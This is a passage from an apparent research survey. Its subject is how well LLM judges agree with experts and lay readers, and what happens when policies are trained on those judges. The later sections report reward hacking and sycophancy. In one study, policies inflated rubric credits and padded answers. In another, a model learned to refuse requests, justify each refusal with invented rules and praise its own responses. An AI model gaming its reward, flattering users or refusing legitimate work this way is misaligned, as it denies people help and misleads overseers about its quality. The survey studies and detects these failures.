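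The third row is more relevant to training and more worrying. All the prompted models in the study scored between 38% and 41% on it, which gives a J of −0.24 to −0.17. Showing GPT-4o five examples raised its score only to 40%. Professional editors had cut clichés, ornate phrasing and needless explanation from the drafts. If the judges' mistakes were mostly cases of preferring the draft, a policy trained on their verdicts would learn to produce them.

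Nine professional writers then tested the reward model on new drafts. For each draft, they ranked the original, a randomly chosen edit by a language model, and the edit that the reward model scored highest out of 20. The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank, 1.58 out of 3, and the writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time (J = 0.32). An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the model's scores for two texts differed by half a point or less on a ten-point scale, compared with 80% when the scores differed by more than three points. If all the scores in a group were close, GRPO would magnify small differences that the writers barely recognised.

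A judge can lose its advantage when the reference verdicts come from a different source. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o was the most accurate prompted judge, at 66.3%. Because chance is 25%, 2q − 1 doesn't apply, but rescaling accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1 gives 0.55. The writing reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on professional edits scored 24%. Its training texts were much shorter, which may partly explain the low score. The labels also differed, because four language models voted on the best story and people checked the result, deciding for themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. GPT-4o's score therefore partly reflects agreement with other language models.

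### Experts and lay readers prefer different texts

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) measured the preferences of experts and lay readers. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all current or former students of leading creative writing programmes, and three language models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The same 28 writers and 131 lay readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while lay readers preferred the AI passage.

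A judge that always chose the AI passage would therefore have a J of −0.65 against these experts and a positive J against the lay readers. In explaining their choices, lay readers mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. An expert quoted in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) rejected one passage for its overwrought similes and for an ending that explained what the paragraph had just shown, though some readers may think such an explanation makes a passage clearer.

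Earlier studies fit the same pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two studies in which average readers rated AI writing above human writing, and two in which literary experts preferred professional writers. One of the first pair included canonical poets such as Shakespeare. The human writers also differed between studies, so the difference in readers isn't the only possible explanation. Model judges split in a similar way on the benchmark by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Their reward model, trained on professionals' edits, predicted crowd workers' verdicts no better than chance, while o3 did better on those verdicts than on the professional edits.

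A developer has to decide whose verdict the reward should copy before asking how accurate the judge is. Readers' verdicts seem the obvious target for an app that writes bedtime stories, and pooling votes from many readers is also cheaper and more consistent than using a few experts, but they are the wrong target for a tool that edits manuscripts for publishers. Training on lay verdicts also risks repetitive writing, because a reader who enjoys one smooth 300-word passage has not seen a hundred others with the same rhythm. A policy that produced that rhythm on every prompt would keep earning the reward.

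A simple preference for human writing wouldn't match expert verdicts either. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned their models on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. A judge that learned only to favour human text, which the benchmark's first row rewards, would be wrong on most of those pairs.

### Functional writing and scoring guides

Summaries, essays and business documents usually have requirements that a judge can check one by one. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) measured how well judges can tell whether a text meets detailed requirements. On the hardest of its three measures, Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.7 and human annotators scored 79.4. A smaller model from the same family scored 60.9, and two general-purpose reward models scored 33 and 45. Explicit requirements therefore help only if the judge is capable enough to apply them. For summaries,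 *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.51 between GPT-4 and human ratings from 2023.

The requirements, not the type of document, seem to help. WritingPreferenceBench includes functional documents such as résumés and proposals, but its annotators gave top marks for originality. Averaging the 14 judges' results for each genre shows that they were not consistently more accurate on these documents.

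| | English | J | Chinese | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 61.7% | 0.23 | 46.5% | −0.07 |
| Fiction | 53.2% | 0.06 | 65.7% | 0.31 |

Scoring guides can produce high agreement on fiction too. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people agreed with each other on 91.6% of ratings in a sample of 100 stories, and a judge agreed with their combined verdict on 89.9%. The judge's agreement was slightly lower than the people's on measures of quality and slightly higher on measures of diversity, which the paper attributes to comparing the judge with a combined verdict. These figures can't be converted into J without the share of stories that received each rating.

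Other high figures come from adding the judge to a group of human raters. In the study of Persian proverbs, the reliability of three students' ratings of fit fell only from 0.88 to 0.87 when Gemini 2.5 Pro joined as a fourth rater. Both figures measure the reliability of the raters' average, which can stay high when three raters agree closely and the fourth agrees with them less. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the two figures imply a correlation of about 0.71 between two students and 0.54 between Gemini and a student. Adding a judge that rated at random would still have left the reliability at about 0.69.

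*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, concludes that language models' ratings agree closely with people's when they are averaged over many stories to rank whole story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories. On one scale of psychological depth, people's ratings had a reliability of 0.72, while the correlation between models' and people's ratings averaged 0.51. Even accuracy on individual pairs may not predict how well a judge works in training, since *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the creative-writing judges that did better on a fixed test set were worse sources of reward.

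## Advice: how often judges agree with counsellors and other advisers

When GPT-4 chose between two answers to questions about diet or mental health, it agreed with lay people 80% of the time, but with dietitians only 64% and with clinical psychologists 60%. Either the professional or the person being advised can judge advice, and they can prefer different answers. A client may prefer the answer that takes their side in an argument, while a counsellor may prefer the one that asks how the other person saw it. If a language model judge shares the client's preference, measuring its agreement with clients won't reveal that it disagrees with counsellors.

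### Dietitians, psychologists and lay people

These figures come from *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote 25 questions in each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people per field chose the better answer to each question, and so did a GPT-4 judge.

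| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

The judge's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a share of the 25 questions and that the researchers compared the judge with each group's majority. If so, J is 0.28 against the dietitians, 0.20 against the psychologists and 0.60 against the lay people. As in the mediation study, the rate at which two experts agree is then too low a standard for agreement with a majority. By the earlier formula for equally accurate experts, a single dietitian should match a reliable majority about 85% of the time and a single psychologist about 83%. The judge's rate is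 more than 20 points lower in each case.

With only 25 questions, the 95% confidence interval around the 60% figure runs from about 41% to 77%. Szymanski and colleagues report that the gap between experts and lay people is highly significant, but the difference between 15 and 20 questions out of 25 is too small for that. They probably tested individual votes, which all depend on the same 25 verdicts from the judge. Every pair also compared GPT-4o with an older model, so a judge that merely preferred GPT-4o's style would agree with anyone who usually preferred GPT-4o's answers.

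The experts' explanations are more informative than the agreement rates. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to an answer that failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. The judge's explanations often left out such faults and repeated details from the answers instead. But the judge produced these explanations after choosing, so they may not show what determined its choice.

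The judge also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. Experts sometimes valued detail too, but often wanted a short answer that a client could absorb. One psychologist noted that too much information might make a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder worry more. The judge's preference for detail could become an exploitable error, like the attorneys' preference for longer memos. But the judge often shared the experts' preference for referrals to a professional, and occasionally their preference for a positive tone.

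### How judges rated counselling answers

In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to evaluate answers to 100 real questions from CounselChat, a website where licensed therapists reply to the public. Each question had four answers, one from a therapist on the site and three from language models. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source, giving 2,000 evaluations in total. They rated overall quality, empathy, specificity, factual consistency, toxicity and whether the answer gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. They agreed well on overall quality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82.

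Nine language models then rated the same answers. The table gives average scores for overall quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and the last row is calculated from the published scores.

| Rater | Llama 3.3's answers | GPT-4's answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers | Therapists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4.29 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 3.10 | 3.43 | 3.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.67 | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.79 |
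| GPT-4 | 5.00 | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.33 |
| Average of nine judges | 4.73 | 4.08 | 4.37 | 4.01 |

All nine judges agreed with the professionals that Llama's answers were best. Li, Yao and colleagues emphasise that every judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4, whereas the professionals put Gemini last among the models. But the professionals' scores for the two differed by only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance.

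The judges' leniency is a more serious problem, and they were most lenient with the worst answers. On average they overrated Llama's answers by 0.44 points and the therapists' by 1.41. GPT-4 and two Llama judges gave Llama's answers an average of 5 out of 5, so a policy that wrote equally good answers would get identical rewards in nearly every group and learn almost nothing.

The judges were worse at finding harmful content. Li, Yao and colleagues asked them to copy out any problematic sentences, then compared these with the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

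| Fault | Sentences flagged by professionals | Found by GPT-5 | Found by the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 61 | 8 | 17 (Llama 3.3) |
| Factual error | 102 | 37 | 46 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Toxic language | 111 | 1 | 3 (GPT-3.5-turbo) |

J can't be higher than the share of faults a judge finds, which is 1 − FPR, and it is lower if the judge also flags sound sentences. J is therefore at most 0.28 for medical advice, 0.45 for factual errors and 0.03 for toxic language. All 46 factual errors that Gemini found were in the therapists' answers. It found none of the 27 in answers written by language models, the kind of answer a policy would produce.

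The professionals didn't agree closely on individual sentences either. Of the 451 sentences that at least one of the five flagged as medical advice, only 61 were flagged by more than one. A judge that misses one professional's objection may therefore agree with the other four. That explanation is weaker for the sentences in the table, because at least two professionals flagged each one independently.

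### Asking about one fault at a time

More specific instructions might make a judge stricter. *CounselBench* tests this with 120 further questions that ten professionals wrote to provoke six faults, such as suggesting a medication or speculating about symptoms. Nine models answered the questions, and five other professionals decided whether each answer contained the fault. Eight judges did the same, using a definition and an example of the fault.

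The eight judges' accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%. The professionals found the fault in about 26% of answers, so a judge that never reported it would have been right about 74% of the time, at least as often as any of the eight. The published accuracies and F1 scores, combined with that 26%, give approximate error rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught about 57% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones. GPT-5 caught 60% and wrongly flagged 30%. J is about 0.3 for both and lower for the other six.

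The judges now reported too many faults. GPT-4.1 found medication suggestions in 49% of answers, while the professionals found them in 7%. For speculation about symptoms, the figures were 73% and 39%. GPT-4.1 may have counted any mention of a drug or diagnosis, while the professionals considered context. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may explain why an earlier study found very little agreement on mental health. But in *CounselBench*, narrow yes-or-no questions mostly changed the direction of the errors. A policy trained on the stricter verdicts might never mention medication, even when asked about it.

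### Guidance, empathy and safety

A judge may also be reliable on some qualities of advice and unreliable on others. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges with three experts who had psychiatric training, using 1,000 conversations with ten answers each and seven five-point scales. The judges ranked nine models much as the experts did on guidance and informativeness, with intraclass correlations of 0.85 to 0.95, but the correlations for safety were only 0.26 to 0.69. The judges overrated empathy most, by 0.58 to 0.82 points.

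These correlations compare the models' averages over all the conversations, which are easier to rank than two answers to the same person. The correlations for safety are low partly because the experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. Safety scores would also vary little in training if nearly all of a policy's answers were safe.

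*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) also found that judge agreement differed between general preference and safety. Its judge agreed with individual clinicians on overall preference more often than the clinicians agreed with each other, but less often on safety. The clinicians preferred one model to the base model on every dimension, so a judge could have matched many of their overall preferences just by favouring that model.

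### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases on average.

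In an experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and rated the model's responses 9% higher in quality.

Users rated the quality of the sycophantic model's advice 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a random rating of the sycophantic model would be higher than a random rating of the other model about 59% of the time. If the less sycophantic advice is better, users have a J of roughly −0.18 as judges of this trait. The preference is mild, but a policy can affirm anyone about anything, so this habit would earn a little extra reward on almost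 every question.

Outsiders may notice what the user misses, as the Reddit voters did, but replacing the user with a stranger may not be enough. In a second experiment, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and answered from that person's point of view, and they too rated the sycophantic response higher. Raters probably need instructions to consider both sides of the conflict.

It is less certain that judges share the users' taste for affirming answers, but it is plausible, because the GPT-4 judge agreed with lay people more than with psychologists, and the judges in the study by Badawi and colleagues overrated empathy. None of these studies had judges and counsellors choose between an affirming answer and a challenging one. Cheng and colleagues used a language model judge only to classify whether an answer affirmed the user. For the Reddit conflicts, the only human standard is lay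 opinion, and even perfect agreement with it wouldn't show that a counsellor would approve.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) compared judges with experts on sycophancy itself, though in emergency medicine. For each of 95 conversations, two physicians and a panel of three judges decided whether a model had given in to a simulated patient. Kappa was 0.936 between the two physicians, and 0.957 and 0.936 between each physician and the panel. The panel and the physicians reported capitulation in almost the same share of conversations, so J is also about 0.95. Judges can therefore recognise this kind of sycophancy when asked about it directly, though they might still reward it when asked which answer is better.

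The panel did less well on evasive answers. One physician classed 5% of the conversations as avoidance and the other 11%, but the panel classed none that way and labelled more as appropriate refusals than either physician did. A developer who used these labels to penalise sycophancy might train a model to dodge the patient's request instead of explaining why the request was a bad idea.

### Effects on the person advised

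These agreement studies don't measure what happens after people receive advice, which is another way to judge it. Szymanski and colleagues wrote their own questions, so there was nobody to follow up. *CounselBench* used questions that people had posted before 2022, and the professionals rated the language models' answers only as text. Li and colleagues describe a study closer to treatment, in which a judge and blinded clinicians assessed how effectively a language model agent changed behaviour over several sessions of recovery from substance use. Those assessments still don't measure whether patients used less.

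Cheng and colleagues measured how advice affected the people who received it, but only by asking them straight after the conversation what they intended to do. The study doesn't show whether participants later apologised or whether their relationships recovered. Financial advice might be easier to follow up because gains and losses are on record, but none of these studies covers it. Developers can most easily record whether users come back, but that would be a poor substitute for measuring whether the advice helped, because participants were also more willing to return to the sycophantic model.

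## What happened when models were trained on such judges

Agreement only roughly predicts training results. Training on judges that agreed more closely with a stronger grader usually produced better policies. But judges with nearly equal agreement sometimes produced opposite results, and some of the highest-scoring policies had learned to fool the graders. The training runs cover medicine, science, instruction following and general requests, including creative writing, but none focused specifically on legal work or counselling.

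### Rubrics as rewards in medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. A language model guided by a reference answer wrote a rubric for each question, with an average of 7.5 criteria. They used GRPO with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

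The judge in the best version read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10 instead of adding up separate verdicts. The resulting policy scored up to 31% higher (relative) on HealthBench than a policy trained with a judge that gave the same kind of score without a rubric. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

In a smaller experiment that shows where the medical gain came from, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

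| What the training judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with reference answers | 35.9% |

Writing the rubrics without reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points. Those rubrics worked barely better than showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric, so the knowledge in the reference mattered about as much as the rubric format. To get the full gain, a developer still needs a good answer to every training question.

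In this study, giving judges a rubric improved both their agreement with practitioners and the results of training on their scores. Judges of several sizes scored pairs of answers, one approved by practitioners and the other an altered version of it. With a rubric, every judge picked the approved answer more often, and the smaller judges improved most. In training, the rubric helped most when the judge was a small model, Qwen-7B-Instruct, and the policy trained on its scores gained 4.7 points.

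For the HealthBench results, however, GPT-4o-mini graded the test answers as well as the training answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have scored well on the test. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem.

### A weaker and a stronger judge of the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used separate graders for training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the trained models' answers with the same rubrics.

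Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria. It wrongly marked a criterion as met in 10.3% of cases and wrongly marked one as not met in 6.8%. The paper calls these figures false positive and false negative rates, but together with the agreement rate they add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. In a sample of the untrained model's medical answers, the panel found about 29% of the criteria met. If that share applies here too,

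FPR = 10.3 / 71 = 14.5%

FNR = 6.8 / 29 = 23.4%

J = 1 − 0.145 − 0.234 = 0.62

Treating the published figures as error rates would have given 0.83. The other J values in the table come from the same calculation, with a share of 30% for science.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel | Approximate J | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 0.62 | 39%, rising to 65% |
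| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 0.57 | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 0.82 | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 0.84 | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last column tracks what the policy was learning. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge marked as met but hadn't at the previous check, and counted how many were rejected by all three panel models.

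By the shares above, about a third of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave before training were already wrong, so the starting figure of 39% isn't a sign of exploitation. Some of the later growth could also occur without exploitation, because once a policy stops improving, more of its new credits will come from the judge's ordinary mistakes. But ordinary mistakes don't explain why GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

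Training on the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, still improved the policy. GPT-4.1 graded both medical policies on HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 21.4%. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained on GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.6%. By this measure, both judges were accurate enough to train on, though the GPT-4o-mini run would have produced a better policy if it had stopped earlier. The result suggests that the gains Gunjal and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini were at least partly real.

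Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit, and found no single trigger. In 36% of them, the judge had accepted part of a requirement as if it were the whole. In 35%, it had credited something the answer implied but never stated, or a claim without the explanation the criterion required. In the other 29%, it had accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic instead of the exact claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. These errors resemble those of the arithmetic verifier that accepted near misses, which also caused a plateau rather than a collapse.

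Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also exploited the weaker judge. The share of its new credits that were wrong again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each setting had only one training run.

Comparing the two judges with medical experts would have given less warning. On about 3,200 criteria marked by experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.802. By the conversion used earlier for HealthBench, J is about 0.53 and 0.60, a small difference for two judges that affected training so differently. The three panel models scored between 0.797 and 0.809, so they matched the experts only about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, and their verdicts can't stand in for those of physicians. However, the experts had marked answers by older GPT-4 models, and the gap between the two judges might have been larger on the policy's own answers.

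Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when to stop.

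### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the untrained model. The panel first used the rubrics and preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. It then repeated the comparison without the rubrics and preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

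| Quality, scored from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria for including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature made up 90.2% of the rubrics' points, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Meeting more inclusion criteria was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of false claims, so the extra errors may be due to the longer answers.

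A more accurate judge reduced this damage without removing it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.3 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The preference for the untrained model depends partly on the instructions for grading without a rubric, under which a long list with several errors should score below a shorter answer with none. Physicians didn't grade these answers, and it isn't obvious which they would have chosen. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* tended to prefer longer documents, while some of the psychologists and dietitians in the study of advice wanted shorter answers. The result was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Among those with a clear winner both with and without the rubric, the panel without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57%, compared with 82% for the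 medical questions.

Adding criteria about what to avoid didn't help in the one direct test of that remedy. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria for common pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily foresee which mistakes the model being trained will make. HealthBench may also be a poor test of such criteria, because about three-quarters of its own points reward a response for what it includes.

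*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports another rubric-related failure. In early experiments, models trained to complete a checklist sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. A judge that checks whether each topic appears could accept the overview without misapplying the checklist.

Two later papers propose ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, which should make it harder for the policy to tailor answers to particular criteria but can't penalise faults the rubric doesn't cover. It also has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade answers every 20 steps, and records the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This would reveal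 a lenient training judge but not an incomplete rubric, since both judges use the same rubric.

### Judges with similar agreement and opposite results

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether agreement predicts training results. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge in the rubric runs, as the reference judge. It scored answers to a broad mix of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies on each judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps.

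In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between each judge and the reference judge. "Reward hacking" means that the training judge's scores kept rising but the reference judge's did not.

| Training judge | Agreement | Result according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
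| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, first copied the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Score kept rising |
| 8B, first copied the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Score kept rising |

Agreement didn't distinguish the judges that led to reward hacking from the others. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet policies trained on it still learned to exploit it. An 8B judge and a 4B judge had almost identical agreement, but only one of them led to reward hacking.

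Agreement predicted policy quality better among judges of the same kind. With larger judges that didn't reason, reward hacking started later and policies reached a higher peak before it began. When the researchers shortened the reasoning that the 8B judge copied from about 980 tokens to 200 and then to 43, its agreement fell from 0.893 to 0.860 and then to 0.799, and the policies trained on it got worse.

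Judges that chose between two answers showed the same pattern. An 8B judge that didn't reason matched the reference judge on 90% of pairs (J = 0.80), yet the policy trained on it ended up severely reward hacking. The mathematics policy still learned with 40% of its rewards flipped, which gives a J of only 0.2, but those errors were random.

The two judges whose policies kept improving also failed. The Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to refuse requests, justify each refusal with an invented rule, and add text praising its own response. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. The reference judge gave these outputs high scores, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help.

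The strategy also led to inflated scores from a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing section, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). A developer who relied on that score would have concluded that an 8-billion-parameter model was one of the best writers available. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies that started from two other models did worse on the benchmark.

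This is a problem for the definition of the trainable range, which requires a measurement independent of the training judge. The reference judge wasn't fully independent, because the training judges had learned from it. GPT-4.1 was independent but had the same weakness. In this case, reading a few outputs was a better check than a second model's scores.

The length of training matters too. The policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had learned the strategy. The rubric runs by Mahmoud and colleagues ended before 500 steps. GPT-OSS-120B showed no growing exploitation in that time, but that doesn't mean it would be safe in a longer run.

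### How soon policies find a bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a weakness in the judging to see how quickly a policy would find it. One judge scored each answer with a rubric. A second judge checked for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found that feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout.

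They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The table shows when the exploitation began, which is the point where the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
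|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The first three rows show HealthBench scores, and the others show scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Training without a bonus raised the untrained model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench and from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench.

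The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Features with higher ratios generally spread sooner, probably because the policy picked them up while learning to write better answers. This fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that features of good answers spread easily.

In the arithmetic experiments, however, a rare feature of bad answers faded. Self-praise was also a feature of bad answers, but it eventually spread in both datasets and did the most damage. The size of the bonus may explain the difference, because the rubric score runs from 0 to 1 and an answer with the feature could be much worse than another and still receive a higher reward. Wang and colleagues tried bonuses between 0.3 and 1 and found that features with lower odds ratios still took longer to spread.

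A short test run could therefore miss the most harmful weakness. After 400 steps, the policy had exploited words, blessings and layout, but not yet self-praise. In two settings, blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench, the policy didn't exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for it to find in the time available.

Arena-Hard, which uses a model as its judge, again did not show the damage. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus, but it scored almost 10 points lower than that policy on IFBench.

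Exploitation was easier to detect by comparing answers over time than by examining each step separately. Wang and colleagues gave a language model agent the training logs without telling it about the bonus and let it compare early answers with later ones. The agent placed the start of exploitation within seven steps of the true point in four of the six runs and within 82 steps in all of them. Two monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect exploitation in three of the six runs.

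These experiments show how a given kind of bias affects a policy, but they don't measure how often judges have that bias. The rubric judge may also have had biases of its own, and all the runs used one small model.

### Accuracy and the spread of scores

An accurate judge with no exploitable errors can still be a poor source of reward if it gives a policy's outputs nearly the same score. Accuracy on a test set measures only how often the judge scores the better of two outputs higher, not by how much, and test sets often pair outputs that differ a lot.

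Suppose a judge's scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the better output in each test pair deserves a score 0.2 higher, the judge chooses correctly 99.8% of the time. If the policy's own outputs differ by only 0.02, the same judge chooses correctly 61% of the time, and J drops from almost 1 to 0.22. GRPO's rescaling doesn't help, because it magnifies the random variation as much as the real differences. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't rescale, the average update also becomes ten times smaller.

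Bunched scores may have contributed to the poor result of Lv and colleagues' least accurate reward model. To guard against bunching, Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, and used that average as the reward instead of the judge's whole-number score. Two answers that would both have received a 7 could then get different rewards. This doesn't help once a policy has learned to earn the maximum every time, as most policies trained on the non-reasoning judges eventually did.

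### Wrong reference labels for clinical risk scores

The medical runs above depend on models' opinions of an answer, whereas a patient's risk score has a correct value, at least when the record contains the necessary information. The LACE score for hospital readmission, for example, adds points for the length of stay, an emergency admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. The reward can be computed by comparing the policy's total with a reference label, but someone has to create that label first.

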